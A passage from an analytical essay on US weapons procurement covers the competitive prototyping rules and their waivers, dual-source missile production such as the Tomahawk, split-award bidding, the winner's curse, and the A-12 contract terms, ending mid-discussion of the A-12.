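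GAO has finished its 2026 review of F-35 production and modernisation, but the public cannot read it. Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, writes that the Pentagon restricted the whole document for the first time in more than two decades of such reviews. The program office says, according to Swissinfo's *Pentagon ‘blocked’ critical F-35 fighter jet report*, that combining performance, readiness and subcontractors' data would endanger operations. Bill Sweetman, an aviation expert and former Northrop Grumman executive, suspects the report would show more delays.

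### The case for a narrow contest

Defenders of the contest can fairly object to judging it by this list. The Pentagon called the phase concept demonstration, or program definition and risk reduction, and never claimed to be testing a finished fighter. Vertical landing was the most doubtful part of the design, and Warwick wrote beforehand that completing the vertical landing trials would be the phase's crowning achievement. The $2.2 billion was less than 1 percent of the 2001 estimate for the whole program. For that money the Pentagon learned that a shaft-driven fan could lift a supersonic fighter, and it saw the trouble with Boeing's system before committing itself. The Marine Corps now flies F-35s with the same kind of lift fan. Two complete prototypes, with weapons and working software, would have cost many times more and delayed the choice by years, and much of their electronics would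 have been out of date when production began.

This is a good defence of the demonstrators, but it doesn't justify everything the Pentagon did with the result. In October 2001 the Pentagon used a contest about lift and handling to award Lockheed full development of all three versions, winner-take-all. Lockheed's figures for structural weight, software and production costs were still mostly estimates, and after the award no rival was paid to work on the same problems.

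## The Pentagon's competitive prototyping rules of 2007 and 2009

On 19 September 2007, six years after the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35, its acting head of acquisition, John Young, told the armed services that every pending and future program must have at least two teams building rival prototypes early on. According to Inside Defense, he complained that the department had based troubled programs on "paper proposals", which left contractors to sort out "myriad technical issues" during full development, the expensive phase that starts at Milestone B.

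Young argued that rival prototypes would reduce technical risk, validate designs, test manufacturing processes and get weapons into service sooner (Nextgov, *Young promises acquisition changes*, 2007). He also hoped the work would improve the skills of government engineers and attract younger ones (Boehm and Lane, *Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) to Help Execute Competitive Prototyping (CP)*, 2008).

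The policy quickly changed some plans. An official had told lawmakers protecting the interests of Huntsville, Alabama, a centre of missile work, that the military would pick one contractor to develop a new missile called JAGM. A few months later, Scientific American reported, the lawmakers were unhappy to learn that at least two teams would compete instead.

### What section 203 required

A later head of acquisition could have withdrawn Young's policy with another memorandum. In May 2009 Congress made it law, in section 203 of the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act. The section applied to major programs, which then meant those expected to spend more than $365 million on research and development or $2.19 billion on procurement, in 2000 prices. Each program had to plan for competitive prototypes before Milestone B. If prototyping the whole weapon was not feasible, the firms could prototype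 critical subsystems instead.

The official who approved a program's milestones could waive the requirement on only two grounds:

- the prototypes would cost more than the benefits expected from them over the weapon's life, including better performance and more mature technology
- the department could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives

Even with a waiver, the program had to build a single prototype if the benefits exceeded the cost and national security allowed it. The official had 30 days to explain the waiver to Congress. If the waiver was based on cost, GAO then had 60 days to review the reasoning, and it could criticise the waiver but not overturn it.

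### Eight waivers

Fast (2016) counted about 28 programs the law had covered by early 2016 in *An Assessment of Early Competitive Prototyping for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. Thirteen did some early prototyping, eight received waivers and seven did neither. Those seven went straight into full development, and Fast suggests their managers may have assumed this excused them from prototyping. He argues it did not, because each program still had to pass Milestone B.

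All eight waivers relied on cost. One, for the system that controls a set of polar communications satellites, cited national security as well. Fast lists what the services expected rival or duplicate prototypes to cost and to be worth, in millions of dollars:

| Program | Cost | Benefit | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army armoured vehicle (AMPV) | 341 | 0 | 31 |
| B-2 bomber defensive system | 524.8 | 6.3 | not known |
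| Combat rescue helicopter | 725 | 12 | not known |
| Polar satellite control system | 49 | 0 | 6 to 24 |
| F-15 electronic warfare system | 116.3 | 7.2 | 41 |
| Army defence against drones and cruise missiles | 208.5 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Navy refuelling ship | 1,350 | 370 | 60 |
| Presidential helicopter | 3,380 | 542 | 16 |

The usual argument for a waiver was that the technology was already mature. GAO noted, for example, that the Navy had lowered the presidential helicopter's required range, speed and passenger capacity so that it could fit proven equipment into a helicopter already in production. GAO generally found the waivers consistent with the law. In *Department of Defense's Waiver of Competitive Prototyping Requirement* (2015), it accepted the F-15 analysis, partly because the Air Force's independent cost agency had checked the program office's figures. For some of the other waivers,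 it questioned whether the services had considered enough ways of prototyping or had tried hard enough to put a value on the benefits.

GAO also objected whenever a program with a waiver planned to use a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs. This was a good objection because a contractor should have been willing to accept a fixed price if the technology really was mature, and if it was too risky for that, a prototype might have been worth building. The services replied that the remaining risk lay in software and in making the parts work together, but prototypes can test those too.

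Six of the waivers discussed the delay that prototyping would cause, but none included the cost of that delay in their estimates of what prototyping would cost. Including it would have strengthened the case for skipping the prototypes.

The zeros in the benefit column are hard to believe, because even a program built from proven parts has some chance of an unpleasant surprise. The expected benefit should be small, but above zero. A less obvious problem is that the F-15 estimate assigns no value to having a rival contractor. The Air Force expected prototypes to cost $38.3 million from one contractor and $116.3 million from two, but it put the benefit at $7.2 million in both cases.

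### When a second prototype pays

A second prototype costs a known sum now. Its main benefit comes only if it changes a decision that would have been costly to get wrong, so it is worth buying when:

chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the second prototype

For the F-15 system, the extra cost was $78 million. A 10 percent chance of avoiding a mistake would justify that expense if the mistake would cost more than $780 million. If the chance were 1 percent, the mistake would have to cost more than $7.8 billion.

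The cost of prototypes varies a lot. Smith, Barbour and colleagues (1981), in *The Use of Prototypes in Weapon System Development*, a RAND study for the Air Force, found that a very simple prototype phase could cost as little as 1 percent of a large program, even with two firms. If nearly the whole weapon had to be built and the purchase was modest, the cost could approach 10 percent for each firm. Suppose that a program costs $10 billion and the wrong choice would waste $2 billion. With simple prototypes the second firm costs about $50 million, and it pays for itself if it has a 2.5 percent chance of preventing the mistake. With nearly complete prototypes it costs $1 billion and needs a 50 percent chance. (The simple prototypes would also reveal less, so their chance is lower.)

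Prototypes can also mislead. Boehm and Lane imagine a buyer choosing between a bold design, which has an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $20 million, and a safe design worth $20 million. Without a test, the buyer should choose the bold design, which is worth $40 million on average. A perfect test would raise the average to $60 million, because the buyer would switch to the safe design whenever the bold one was going to fail. No test is therefore worth more than the $20 million difference between these averages.

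Now suppose that a $5 million prototype rejects 10 percent of good bold designs and passes 20 percent of bad ones. Wrongly rejecting a good design costs $80 million, wrongly passing a bad one costs $40 million, and the design is equally likely to be good or bad:

60 − (½ × 10% × 80) − (½ × 20% × 40) = 52

The prototype adds $12 million to the value of the choice, or $7 million after its cost. A more accurate prototype costing $10 million adds only $4 million net, and a perfect one costing $22 million loses $2 million. If the bold design is almost certain to work, even a cheap prototype is hardly worth building. The services made essentially this argument in their waivers.

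This also explains why a close contest can be worth little to the buyer. The result is most likely to change the buyer's choice when two designs look about equally good on paper, but if they really are, the buyer loses little by choosing the wrong one. A second prototype is worth most when the designs look close but one may have a serious hidden fault, as Boeing's X-32 did with its hot exhaust.

### From a rule to a preference

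Congress repealed Section 203 after six years, in November 2015, through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016*, which also ended GAO's reviews of waivers. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, reproduces the replacement and the committees' reasons in *Revision to requirements relating to risk management*. The House Armed Services Committee still considered competitive prototyping a best practice but doubted that it was appropriate for every program.

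Under the new text, officials had to provide for competitive prototypes before Milestone B "to the maximum extent practicable", and for single prototypes if competitive ones were not practicable. If a program built no prototype, officials had to explain why. Prototyping became one of several techniques for managing risk, including simulation, alternative designs, and extra time and money in the plan. The Pentagon's November 2025 reform gave competitive prototyping more weight again.

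### The evidence that prototyping helps

RAND had been recommending prototypes in some circumstances since the 1960s. Perry (1972), in *A Prototype Strategy for Aircraft Development*, a revision of a 1968 paper, argued that the only substantial reason to build a prototype is that the buyer expects to change something as a result. He warned against adding new features unrelated to what the prototype is meant to test. In 1951 the Navy built the XF10F to test wings whose angle could change in flight. The wings worked, but the program failed because the aircraft also had a new, badly designed control system and "flew abominably".

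Smith and colleagues tried to check the benefits against results. They studied four programs of the early 1970s: the Lightweight Fighter, the contest that produced the A-10 attack aircraft, and the Army's contests for an attack helicopter and a transport helicopter. They then compared them with programs of the same period that had no prototype phase. Their results were mixed:

- **Cost.** There was some evidence that costs grew less in programs with prototypes, and the difference was much larger than the cost of the prototypes. But the early estimates may simply have been higher and more accurate, in which case nobody saved any money.
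- **Time.** Among fighters and attack aircraft developed since 1950, a prototype phase made little difference to total development time.
- **Faults.** All four programs found and corrected design faults. The Air Force probably did so more cheaply than it could have in full development, but the Army's prototypes took nearly as much engineering as full development would have.
- **Decisions.** In some cases the tests probably led the buyer to choose a different firm from the one it would have chosen on paper. The runner-up would probably have been nearly as good. Only in the Lightweight Fighter program could the researchers confidently trace larger effects.

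Four programs are too few for a firm conclusion, as Smith and colleagues acknowledged. All four had two competing firms, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of building a prototype from the benefit of having a rival. Interviews give a little more evidence on the effect of a rival, since nearly everyone agreed that contractors responded better to the program office while competing than after one had won. The Air Force relied on this responsiveness and kept its program offices very small, while the Army wrote detailed contracts and used large staffs. The Air Force managers thought their approach had worked very well, though they were judging their own programs.

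Jeffrey Drezner and Meilinda Huang reviewed RAND's prototyping research in 2009, when the new rules were taking effect, and still found the evidence mixed. They thought the history was more useful for identifying the conditions in which prototypes help than for showing that they help in general.

Fast was more positive. He compared each program's current unit cost with the estimate made when full development began. Unit cost had fallen by a median of 4.9 percent in the eleven programs that had early prototypes and usable figures, and by a median of 0.1 percent in the seven with neither a prototype nor a waiver. Fast concluded that early competitive prototyping reduces unit cost, but his figures don't establish this.

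Fast counts the F-35 among the programs with prototypes and gives it a 5.3 percent fall in unit cost, even though its total estimated cost rose by about 70 percent between 2001 and 2012. He found a fall only because he measured from a baseline set after most of that growth. The program's prototypes, the X-32 and X-35, also flew years before either rule existed, so the program can't be used to judge whether the rules worked.

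Not all of the prototypes had rivals. One program in the group was building plants to destroy chemical weapons, and its "prototypes" were a machine for cutting rockets and another for shearing them. The programs that built prototypes may also have differed from the others in ways that affected cost. Costs changed by only about 1 percent in either direction for the four waived programs with figures, as one would expect if the services had waived the rule for low-risk work.

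The cost comparison is therefore weak, but individual programs show how prototypes can help. In *Weapon Systems* (2017), GAO found that 17 of 22 programs had built prototypes, with or without a rival, before full development. In many of these programs, the results led to more realistic plans for costs, technology and achievable performance.

In 2008 three teams received contracts worth $239.8 million in total to build and test prototypes of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck for the Army and the Marine Corps. According to Fast, all three trucks had trouble in soft soil and fell well short of the required 2,400 miles between serious failures. As with the Lightweight Fighter's acceleration goal, the shared failure suggested that the requirement itself was very demanding. But the services raised the required mine protection during the tests, so the prototypes could not show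 whether a truck could meet the new standard. The program then kept three firms competing with fixed-price contracts for another 22 vehicles each. By 2015 the estimated cost per truck had fallen by 16.2 percent, though the longer competition may have contributed as much to this as the early prototypes.

The Small Diameter Bomb II had the largest fall, 21.3 percent. Boeing and Raytheon spent 42 months on rival versions, with free-flight tests of the bombs and separate tests of the warheads. The development contract that followed also set prices for the first five production lots. Because the Air Force got both priced commitments and a comparative test, the total does not show how much each saved.

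### The Sergeant York

The Army held a direct contest between realistic prototypes and still ended up with one of its best-known failures. In the late 1970s it wanted a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis to protect armoured divisions from planes and helicopters. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics built rival prototypes, and in 1980 the Army had them shoot at drones at Fort Bliss, Texas. By most accounts General Dynamics' gun hit more targets, but in 1981 the Army chose Ford's, which it named the Sergeant York.

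The shoot-off showed that both guns could hit targets on a test range. The Army considered this enough to begin production while Ford was still finishing the design. Later, more realistic tests went badly. In August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun because he judged that it did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify the cost.

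Choosing General Dynamics might have given the Army a better gun, but Soviet helicopters were getting missiles that they could fire from beyond the range of either gun. The Army could not learn from a contest between two guns whether it should be buying a gun at all.

### Drones from Anduril and General Atomics

The Air Force is using a similar approach for its collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose Anduril, a young defence technology company, and General Atomics, an established drone maker, from five competitors to build and fly test aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. At that point the Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026, and officials had said they might buy both.

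This contest differs from the Joint Strike Fighter contest in three useful ways. The Air Force asked for aircraft close to the production version, so it should learn more from the flights about what it would receive. It is buying the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft, so a weakness in one need not decide the choice of the other. It also told the firms it had passed over in 2024 that they could still compete for production, which gives both finalists a reason to keep their prices down even after the flights end.

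## Second producers for missiles

Anduril and General Atomics designed different drones for the Air Force, but for several missiles in the 1980s the Pentagon had a second firm build the same missile as the first. Differences in design could not explain a gap between the two missile makers' prices, so these purchases resembled the example of yardstick competition with two radar makers. The Pentagon mainly hoped to pay less or secure its supply, but it could also learn how much of the first firm's price was necessary.

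### Teaching a competitor to build the missile

In a leader-follower arrangement, the firm that developed the weapon (the leader) helps a second firm (the follower) to make it. This usually takes four steps:

1. The leader hands over the drawings, specifications and test procedures, and gives technical help. The buyer needs to have secured the rights to this material first.
2. The buyer gives the follower small orders without competition, so that it can learn. According to Dominy and colleagues, this typically lasts about two years.
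3. The follower's missiles have to pass qualification tests, which show that they work as well as the leader's.
4. Each year both firms bid for the next lot. The lower bidder gets the larger share, and the other gets enough work to keep its production line open.

The weak point is that the leader has to train its own competitor. When Pratt & Whitney learned to build General Electric's engine for the Navy's F/A-18, General Electric had little reason to give it detailed instructions, and the two firms did not compete until the tenth production lot.

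A leader can also influence who the follower is. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a RAND study by Birkler and Large, describes how the government found a second maker for the navigation unit of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Litton, which had developed the unit, would license its most important parts only to another Litton division. The project office accepted Litton's Canadian subsidiary as the follower. Litton gave examples of its divisions underbidding one another, but the same parent company would profit whichever division won, so their bids were weaker evidence than a real rival's.

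### What the 1984 Act allowed

Before 1985, the Pentagon could split a production order between two firms to support national defence or to keep enough factories ready for a war, but it was unclear whether an agency could do so only to save money. GAO's *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984) explains that the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 settled the matter. From April 1985, the Act allowed but did not require the Pentagon and civil agencies to use two sources if this would increase or maintain competition and would probably reduce costs.

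### Tomahawk

General Dynamics originally built the Tomahawk's airframe and McDonnell Douglas built its guidance system. The project office wanted one firm to guarantee that the complete missile would work, but General Dynamics refused to guarantee McDonnell's guidance system. The office therefore asked each firm to teach the other its half, so that both could build and guarantee the whole missile. Unlike in leader-follower, the teaching went both ways. The firms agreed after the office raised the possibility of bringing in a third company, which it could do because neither firm owned the rights to anything essential.

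Setting up the second producer cost less than 2 percent of the projected production cost of more than 4,000 missiles. The Navy had refused to pay for it, so the two firms bought the tools with their own money and recovered the cost through later sales. The office guaranteed each firm 30 percent of every year's order and let them bid for the other 40 percent. It raised the guarantee to 40 percent each for the first two years if they exchanged the technology on schedule.

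Neither firm was ready to compete in 1984, so each got a learning order for 36 units of the half that was new to it. Competition began with the 1985 order. The prices below are averages in 1985 dollars and leave out the engine and other parts the government supplied.

| Fiscal year | General Dynamics | McDonnell Douglas | Average price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 180 | 120 | 1.041 |
| 1986 | 206 | 139 | 0.957 |
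| 1987 | 160 | 240 | 0.696 |
| 1988 | 332 | 143 | 0.586 |
| 1989 | 99 | 231 | 0.563 |

Pentagon analysts found that prices in the first two years of the contest, 1985 and 1986, were about what the project office had predicted for a single producer. In 1987 McDonnell bid about 15 percent less than General Dynamics and won most of the order. General Dynamics then cut its airframe bid by 35 percent and won 70 percent of the 1988 order. In 1989 McDonnell cut the price of its whole missile by about 40 percent and took the lead again.

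General Dynamics's earlier price had probably included costs or profit that it could have given up sooner, since the company is unlikely to have suddenly learned how to build an airframe for a third less. Such costs could be large. At a missile factory that RAND's researchers visited in 1986, a program without competition had 30 support engineers, while a comparable program with competition had three.

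The guidance sets seem to be an even clearer example. McDonnell had kept the cost of the land-attack version roughly level for three years, then cut it by 5 percent in the first competitive lot. General Dynamics, which was new to guidance, bid far less and stayed below McDonnell in the following years. Government analysts thought the company had underestimated the labour, but it reduced its guidance costs further in 1986 and 1987.

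But these guidance figures are weak evidence. Under the fixed-price contracts that began in 1985, the firms no longer had to separate guidance costs from airframe costs. Birkler and Large therefore used General Dynamics' estimates for its own sets. For McDonnell's land-attack sets, they took the 1984 cost and assumed a standard rate of improvement, as McDonnell had suggested. The 5 percent cut may reflect that assumption more than anything McDonnell did. The Navy could see that the price of the whole missile had fallen, but it had less information than before about why.

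### What it costs to split an order

The main argument against a second producer comes from the learning curve. Suppose the cost of a missile falls by 15 percent each time a firm doubles its total output, which engineers call an 85 percent curve. If the first missile costs $1 million, the second costs $850,000, the fourth $722,500, the thousandth about $198,000 and the two-thousandth about $168,000.

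Adding up the cost of every missile gives:

- one firm builds 2,000: $439 million
- two firms build 1,000 each: $258 million + $258 million = $516 million

Splitting the order costs an extra $77 million, or nearly 18 percent, because neither firm reaches the cheaper second thousand missiles. If the first firm had built them all, its second thousand would have cost $439 million − $258 million = $181 million. For the buyer to break even, the rival has to sell its thousand for that amount, which is 30 percent less than the first firm's thousand costs. If competition makes both firms cut their prices, each cut has to be about 15 percent. Setting up the rival might add another 2 percent to production costs, or $9 million, which would raise the necessary cut to about 17 percent.

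Splitting an order costs more when the learning curve is steeper. Dividing it equally adds about a third to the total on a 75 percent curve, compared with about 11 percent on a 90 percent curve. Smaller yearly orders can also raise costs, however much a firm has already learned. Birkler and Large cite an industry rule of thumb that doubling a factory's production rate lowers its costs by 15 percent. However, the example has the rival start from nothing, while a real follower has the leader's drawings and advice.

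The average price of a Tomahawk fell by 46 percent between 1985 and 1989. A single firm on an 85 percent learning curve would have lowered the price by only about a quarter over the same output. By this rough measure, competition more than made up for the learning lost by splitting production between two firms, but the result depends on the assumed 85 percent curve.

### Guessing the price of a single producer

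To measure the savings, analysts have to compare what the government paid with what a single producer would have charged. They can't observe the single producer's price, so they usually estimate it by drawing a line through the prices of the lots bought before competition began and extending it to the end of the program.

A small difference in the slope of this line can turn an estimated loss into a saving. Suppose that the hundredth missile costs $1 million. After five more doublings, the 3,200th would cost $444,000 on an 85 percent curve and $590,000 on a 90 percent curve. If two competing firms charge $500,000 for it, the government has lost $56,000 if the 85 percent curve is right, or saved $90,000 if the 90 percent curve is.

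The Tomahawk project office assumed, based on the first two lots, that a single producer would have followed an 87.1 percent curve. It left out the next two lots because the coming competition might already have lowered their prices. If it had included them, the curve would have been 86.1 percent and the estimated savings about $500 million smaller. Estimates of the total savings ranged from General Dynamics's $433 million to the project office's $1.5 billion.

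General Dynamics had predicted a 91.6 percent curve for itself, which made competition look good. Most missiles with a single producer did better than that, and in six such programs that Birkler and Large list, the early curves ran from 71 to 85 percent. After 1,600 missiles, the cost of Boeing's air-launched cruise missile, which had one producer, had fallen to 15 percent of the first unit's cost, compared with 23 percent for the Tomahawk. But Boeing had just beaten General Dynamics in a fly-off and had set up competing suppliers of its own, and a McDonnell executive argued that the Tomahawk was a more complex missile. Birkler and Large concluded that the second producer had saved a substantial amount, but that nobody could say exactly how much.

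General Dynamics also argued that the Navy could have gotten the low prices without keeping two producers. In 1985 it had offered fixed prices for taking over the whole order, which it calculated would have saved $189 million. The project office accepted the calculation but replied that General Dynamics had made the offer only because McDonnell was bidding too. This seems right, since General Dynamics' 1988 bid was well below the sole-source price it had projected. The threat of a rival can be enough to lower prices. Two studies that Dominy and colleagues cite found that single producers' prices tended to drop below the predicted curve just before competition began.

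### Do second producers save money?

GAO examined 55 expensive Pentagon items from fiscal year 1981 and confirmed that two firms were making 27 of them at the same time. Price competition was not the main purpose of using two firms for any of the 27, and for 26 of them nobody had compared the costs with the benefits. In 1984, GAO therefore could not tell whether the government had gained or lost, and it called the method's cost-effectiveness unproven. It did find that the newer producer had the lower price for half of the items, despite having on average two years' less experience, so an incumbent's head start was evidently not decisive.

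Later studies reached different conclusions. In *Competition in Defense Acquisition* (1989), Boger, Greer and Liao reviewed seven programs whose data they could verify. Competition had saved money on the TOW and Bullpup missiles and the Rockeye bomb, but lost money on the Shillelagh, Sparrow and Sidewinder missiles and the Mk 46 torpedo. The aerospace industry had been using no more than 76 percent of its capacity when competition saved money, and at least 82 percent when it lost money.

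Boger and colleagues explain this by the risks firms will take. Suppose a firm is unsure what a job will cost. If it badly needs work, it may assume a cost it has only an even chance of meeting, say $98,000, add 10 percent profit, and bid $107,800. If it is busy, it may want a 75 percent chance, so it assumes a cost of $110,000 and bids $121,000. The firm knows the same about the job in both cases, so a buyer who sees the price fall may be learning that the firm is short of work, not that the missile has become cheaper to make. But seven programs are too few to prove the pattern, and the savings depend on guesses about the sole-source price.

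*A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech paper, found losses in all four missile programs it examined. Its results were sensitive to how much a contractor's price would have fallen if it had produced more, which is also a guess, because the extra production did not happen.

The most favourable result comes from Lyon's *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006), which uses many years of data on a group of tactical missiles. It finds that dual sourcing significantly reduced the government's costs, after correcting for how the Pentagon had selected the missiles. The Pentagon brought in a second producer more often when the first had shown quality-control problems, and also when the two firms would find it hard to collude. A missile with quality problems might have been expensive anyway, and a simple comparison would attribute the extra cost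 to the second producer.

In 1984 the Navy stopped accepting the Phoenix, a long-range missile for its F-14 fighter, from Hughes Aircraft because of poor workmanship at the company's factory in Tucson, Arizona. It later brought in Raytheon as a second producer. The Navy already knew about the faults, so Raytheon was mainly useful as a fallback.

Lyon's earlier study, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000), suggests why the other studies conflict. It found no apparent savings for missiles with simple guidance, but for the average complex missile, unit costs were lower by the seventh year of dual sourcing. A short program could therefore lose money where a long one would save it. Lyon left open whether the savings would cover the cost of transferring the technology. According to literature reviews that Dominy and colleagues summarise, the older studies mostly reported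 savings but left out start-up costs, which might cancel the savings entirely.

Lyon's 2006 study deserves more weight than the others because it deals with how the Pentagon chose its missiles. With his earlier result, it suggests that a second producer probably lowers the price of a complex missile that the government buys for many years. The case for a second producer is much weaker when the purchase is small or short.

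### When it pays to lose

A guaranteed share of the order can make losing more profitable than winning. Suppose two firms can each build a missile for $1 million, and the winner of a 100-missile order gets 60 and the loser 40. A firm earns $6 million if it bids $1.1 million per missile and wins, but $8 million if it bids $1.2 million and loses. With an 80–20 split and the same bids, winning would earn $8 million and losing $4 million. Dominy and colleagues therefore recommend lopsided splits, along with a believable threat to give nothing to a firm whose bid is far too high.

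Boger and colleagues show the bids of one unnamed contractor that seems to have understood this. Its price for 20 percent of the order, the share it would get even if it lost, was far above what its earlier costs justified. It also raised its unit price for the largest shares, where it apparently expected no competition, although larger orders should have cost less per missile. It charged more in the second year than in the first.

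Firms can keep prices high even if the buyer guarantees nothing and picks the cheapest combination of bids. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) found that such auctions had "strong collusive features". Suppose either firm could build the whole order for $100 million, or half of it for $40 million because it would not need overtime or extra machines. Each firm bids $60 million for half and $120 million for the whole order. The buyer must pay $120 million either way and splits the order, so each firm makes a profit of $20 million. If one firm offered to build everything for $119 million, it would win but earn only $19 million. Neither firm has a reason to undercut the other, and they never have to discuss it. A contest for the whole order would have pushed the price down to about $100 million.

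*Coordination in split award auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) extends the analysis to firms that do not know each other's costs. Either firm can prevent a split by asking too much for its part, so the two need to make compatible bids. In equilibrium, the price they ask for the split does not vary with each firm's private knowledge of its costs. This is a serious problem for a buyer who wants information, because an efficient firm and an inefficient one submit the same bid.

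For *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (2009), Anton, Brusco and Lopomo obtained two firms' complete bids for a missile over three years, which outsiders rarely see. They withheld the missile's name and adjusted the prices, which are in millions of 2005 dollars.

| | Lowest bid to build everything | Price the Pentagon paid for a split | Range of prices for all possible splits |
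|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 403.9 | 500.0 | 500.0 to 556.5 |
| Year 2 | 480.3 | 547.6 | 536.8 to 548.1 |
| Year 3 | 381.5 | 428.0 | 428.0 to 429.6 |

In the first year the Pentagon paid $96 million extra to keep two producers, which showed both firms that it was willing to pay for a split. By the third year the total price hardly depended on how the Pentagon divided the order, as one would expect if the firms were coordinating without an agreement. Anton and colleagues think the bids fit this explanation but warn against concluding much from one missile. Prices also fell by 22 percent between the second and third years for the same number of missiles, so the Pentagon was still benefiting from the arrangement.

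Some theoretical work supports the other side. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models a buyer who has to keep firms interested in bidding over time, and finds that splitting the order sometimes lowers the expected cost. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, describe contracts that would lead a developer to reveal its true costs. If the developer reports high costs, the buyer stops ordering the new weapon and uses an alternative that costs even more. This works only if the buyer will carry out the threat, which the Pentagon might find difficult with a missile it badly needs.

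### Two suppliers and fewer checks

When the Pentagon negotiates with a single supplier, auditors, engineers and price analysts examine the supplier's costs. The Pentagon can skip much of this work if competition is keeping the price fair. In the 1980s officials applied this exemption to many dual-source contracts without establishing that the firms were competing. GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1989) reports that they wrongly exempted $8.8 billion of noncompetitive dual-source contracts.

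GAO reviewed eight contracts in detail. Officials had accepted the prices of four as fair, but GAO found that they could have cut three of these by a total of $28.9 million if they had examined how the contractors arrived at their prices. Officials used the safeguards on the other four and obtained reductions of more than $30 million. On the exempted contracts, having a second supplier had left the Pentagon knowing less about costs than it would have with only one. The Pentagon told officials in December 1988 to judge each case separately, but GAO complained that the regulation that followed still presumed that two suppliers normally meant adequate competition.

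### The return of the second source

Second producers became rare in the 1990s. Letts and McGinn, in *To help supply chain challenge, DoD should revive Second Sourcing*, blame smaller defence budgets and quality problems in badly run second-source efforts. Smaller orders also made it harder to support two production lines. Interest revived when the war in Ukraine showed how many weapons depended on a single supplier for some essential part. In 2022 the Pentagon set up a team to help contractors with shortages, and in March 2023 it created a Joint Production Accelerator Cell to expand production. Letts and McGinn want the cell to put resilience ahead of immediate savings when it decides where to pay for a second source.

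The Pentagon's "two-to-production" standard of November 2025 made second sources the normal expectation again, at least up to initial production. This should give the Pentagon more fallback suppliers, but may not give it much better information about prices. On the Tomahawk, the serious price cuts came only in the third year of competitive orders, so a program that drops its second supplier after initial production could miss similar cuts.

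## Bids that were too low: the A-12 and the KC-46

When the Tomahawk's two makers cut their prices, the Navy could expect them to deliver at those prices because both were already building the missile. A low bid to develop something new is harder to interpret. The firm may have found a cheaper way to do the work, or it may have underestimated the cost. It may also know the real cost and hope to recover the difference later. The Navy had to judge such a bid for its A-12 attack aircraft in 1988, and the Air Force had to judge one for its KC-46 tanker in 2011.

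### The winner's curse

Suppose that a job will cost 100 whoever does it, but nobody knows this. Each bidder makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 80 to 120. The estimates are right on average, but the buyer picks the lowest one, which is usually too low. On average, *n* estimates divide the range of 40 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the lowest averages:

80 + 40 ÷ (*n* + 1)

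| Bidders | Lowest estimate, on average | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 7 |
| 5 | 87 | 13 |
| 10 | 84 | 16 |

If the firms simply bid their estimates, the winner of a five-way contest can expect to lose 13. Inviting more bidders gives the buyer a lower but less realistic price.

A careful bidder asks what the true cost would probably be if its estimate were the lowest. With four rivals, it adds 13 to its estimate before adding profit, and with one rival it adds 7. It should therefore add more when it has more rivals, although its instinct may be to cut the price. If every firm makes the same correction, the lowest estimate still wins, but the winning bid now averages 100.

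A bidder that expects to renegotiate has less reason to be careful. Suppose a firm expects the job to cost 100 and expects to earn 5 on later work that comes with winning. If the buyer never pays for overruns, the firm can bid 95 and break even. If the buyer usually pays half, the firm can bid 90, because the buyer will cover 5 of the overrun and the later profit will cover the other 5. A buyer known for rescuing its contractors will attract lower bids that are less informative about what the job will cost.

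Bidding 90 in this way is a buy-in, a bid that the firm knows is below its expected cost. The later profit usually comes from production. Dominy and colleagues draw on a 1989 paper by the economist William Rogerson, who treated production profits as a prize for winning the development contract. They add that a contractor can profit from contract changes, which it negotiates after its rivals have gone.

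When the buyer awards the contract, it can't tell a buy-in from an honest mistake or an accurate bid. A firm might bid 90 because it can do the work for 90, because it wrongly believes it can, or because it expects the work to cost 100 but wants to win the contract. The firm has no reason to show the buyer its internal estimate.

### What the gap between two bids can tell the buyer

The losing bid can help the buyer estimate how much the winner will lose. Suppose the buyer receives bids of 85 and 105 and believes both are honest estimates within 20 of the true cost. The cost is then at most 105, which is 20 above the low bid, and at least 85, which is 20 below the high bid. The best guess is the midpoint, 95, so the low bidder should expect to lose 10, half the gap between the bids. If the bids had been 94 and 96, the cost could be anywhere from 76 to 114, but the low bidder's expected loss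 would be only 1.

A wide gap is therefore a warning, but honest bidders often produce wide gaps too. In this example, two honest bidders' estimates differ by 13 on average, and by more than 20 a quarter of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the two firms face the same cost and that neither is buying in. If the low bid is a buy-in, the buyer learns little about the cost from it. If the high bidder has an expensive design or a wasteful factory, the low bid may be realistic. If both firms have made the same mistake, the midpoint is wrong too. To tell these cases apart, the buyer needs an estimate from someone who gains nothing from the award.

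### Two teams for the A-12

In November 1984 the Navy hired two teams to work on a stealthy carrier-based bomber that would replace its A-6 Intruder. One team was McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, and the other was Northrop, Grumman and Vought. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics the contract for full development. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives its terms:

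- target cost: $3.981 billion
- target price, including a 10 percent profit: $4.379 billion
- ceiling price: $4.777 billion

The government would pay 60 cents of each dollar above the target cost, and the firms 40 cents, until the price reached the ceiling after an overrun of about $663 million ($398 million ÷ 0.6). The firms would pay for everything beyond that. On paper this protected the Navy well, since it would pay only about $4.8 billion even if development cost $5.8 billion.

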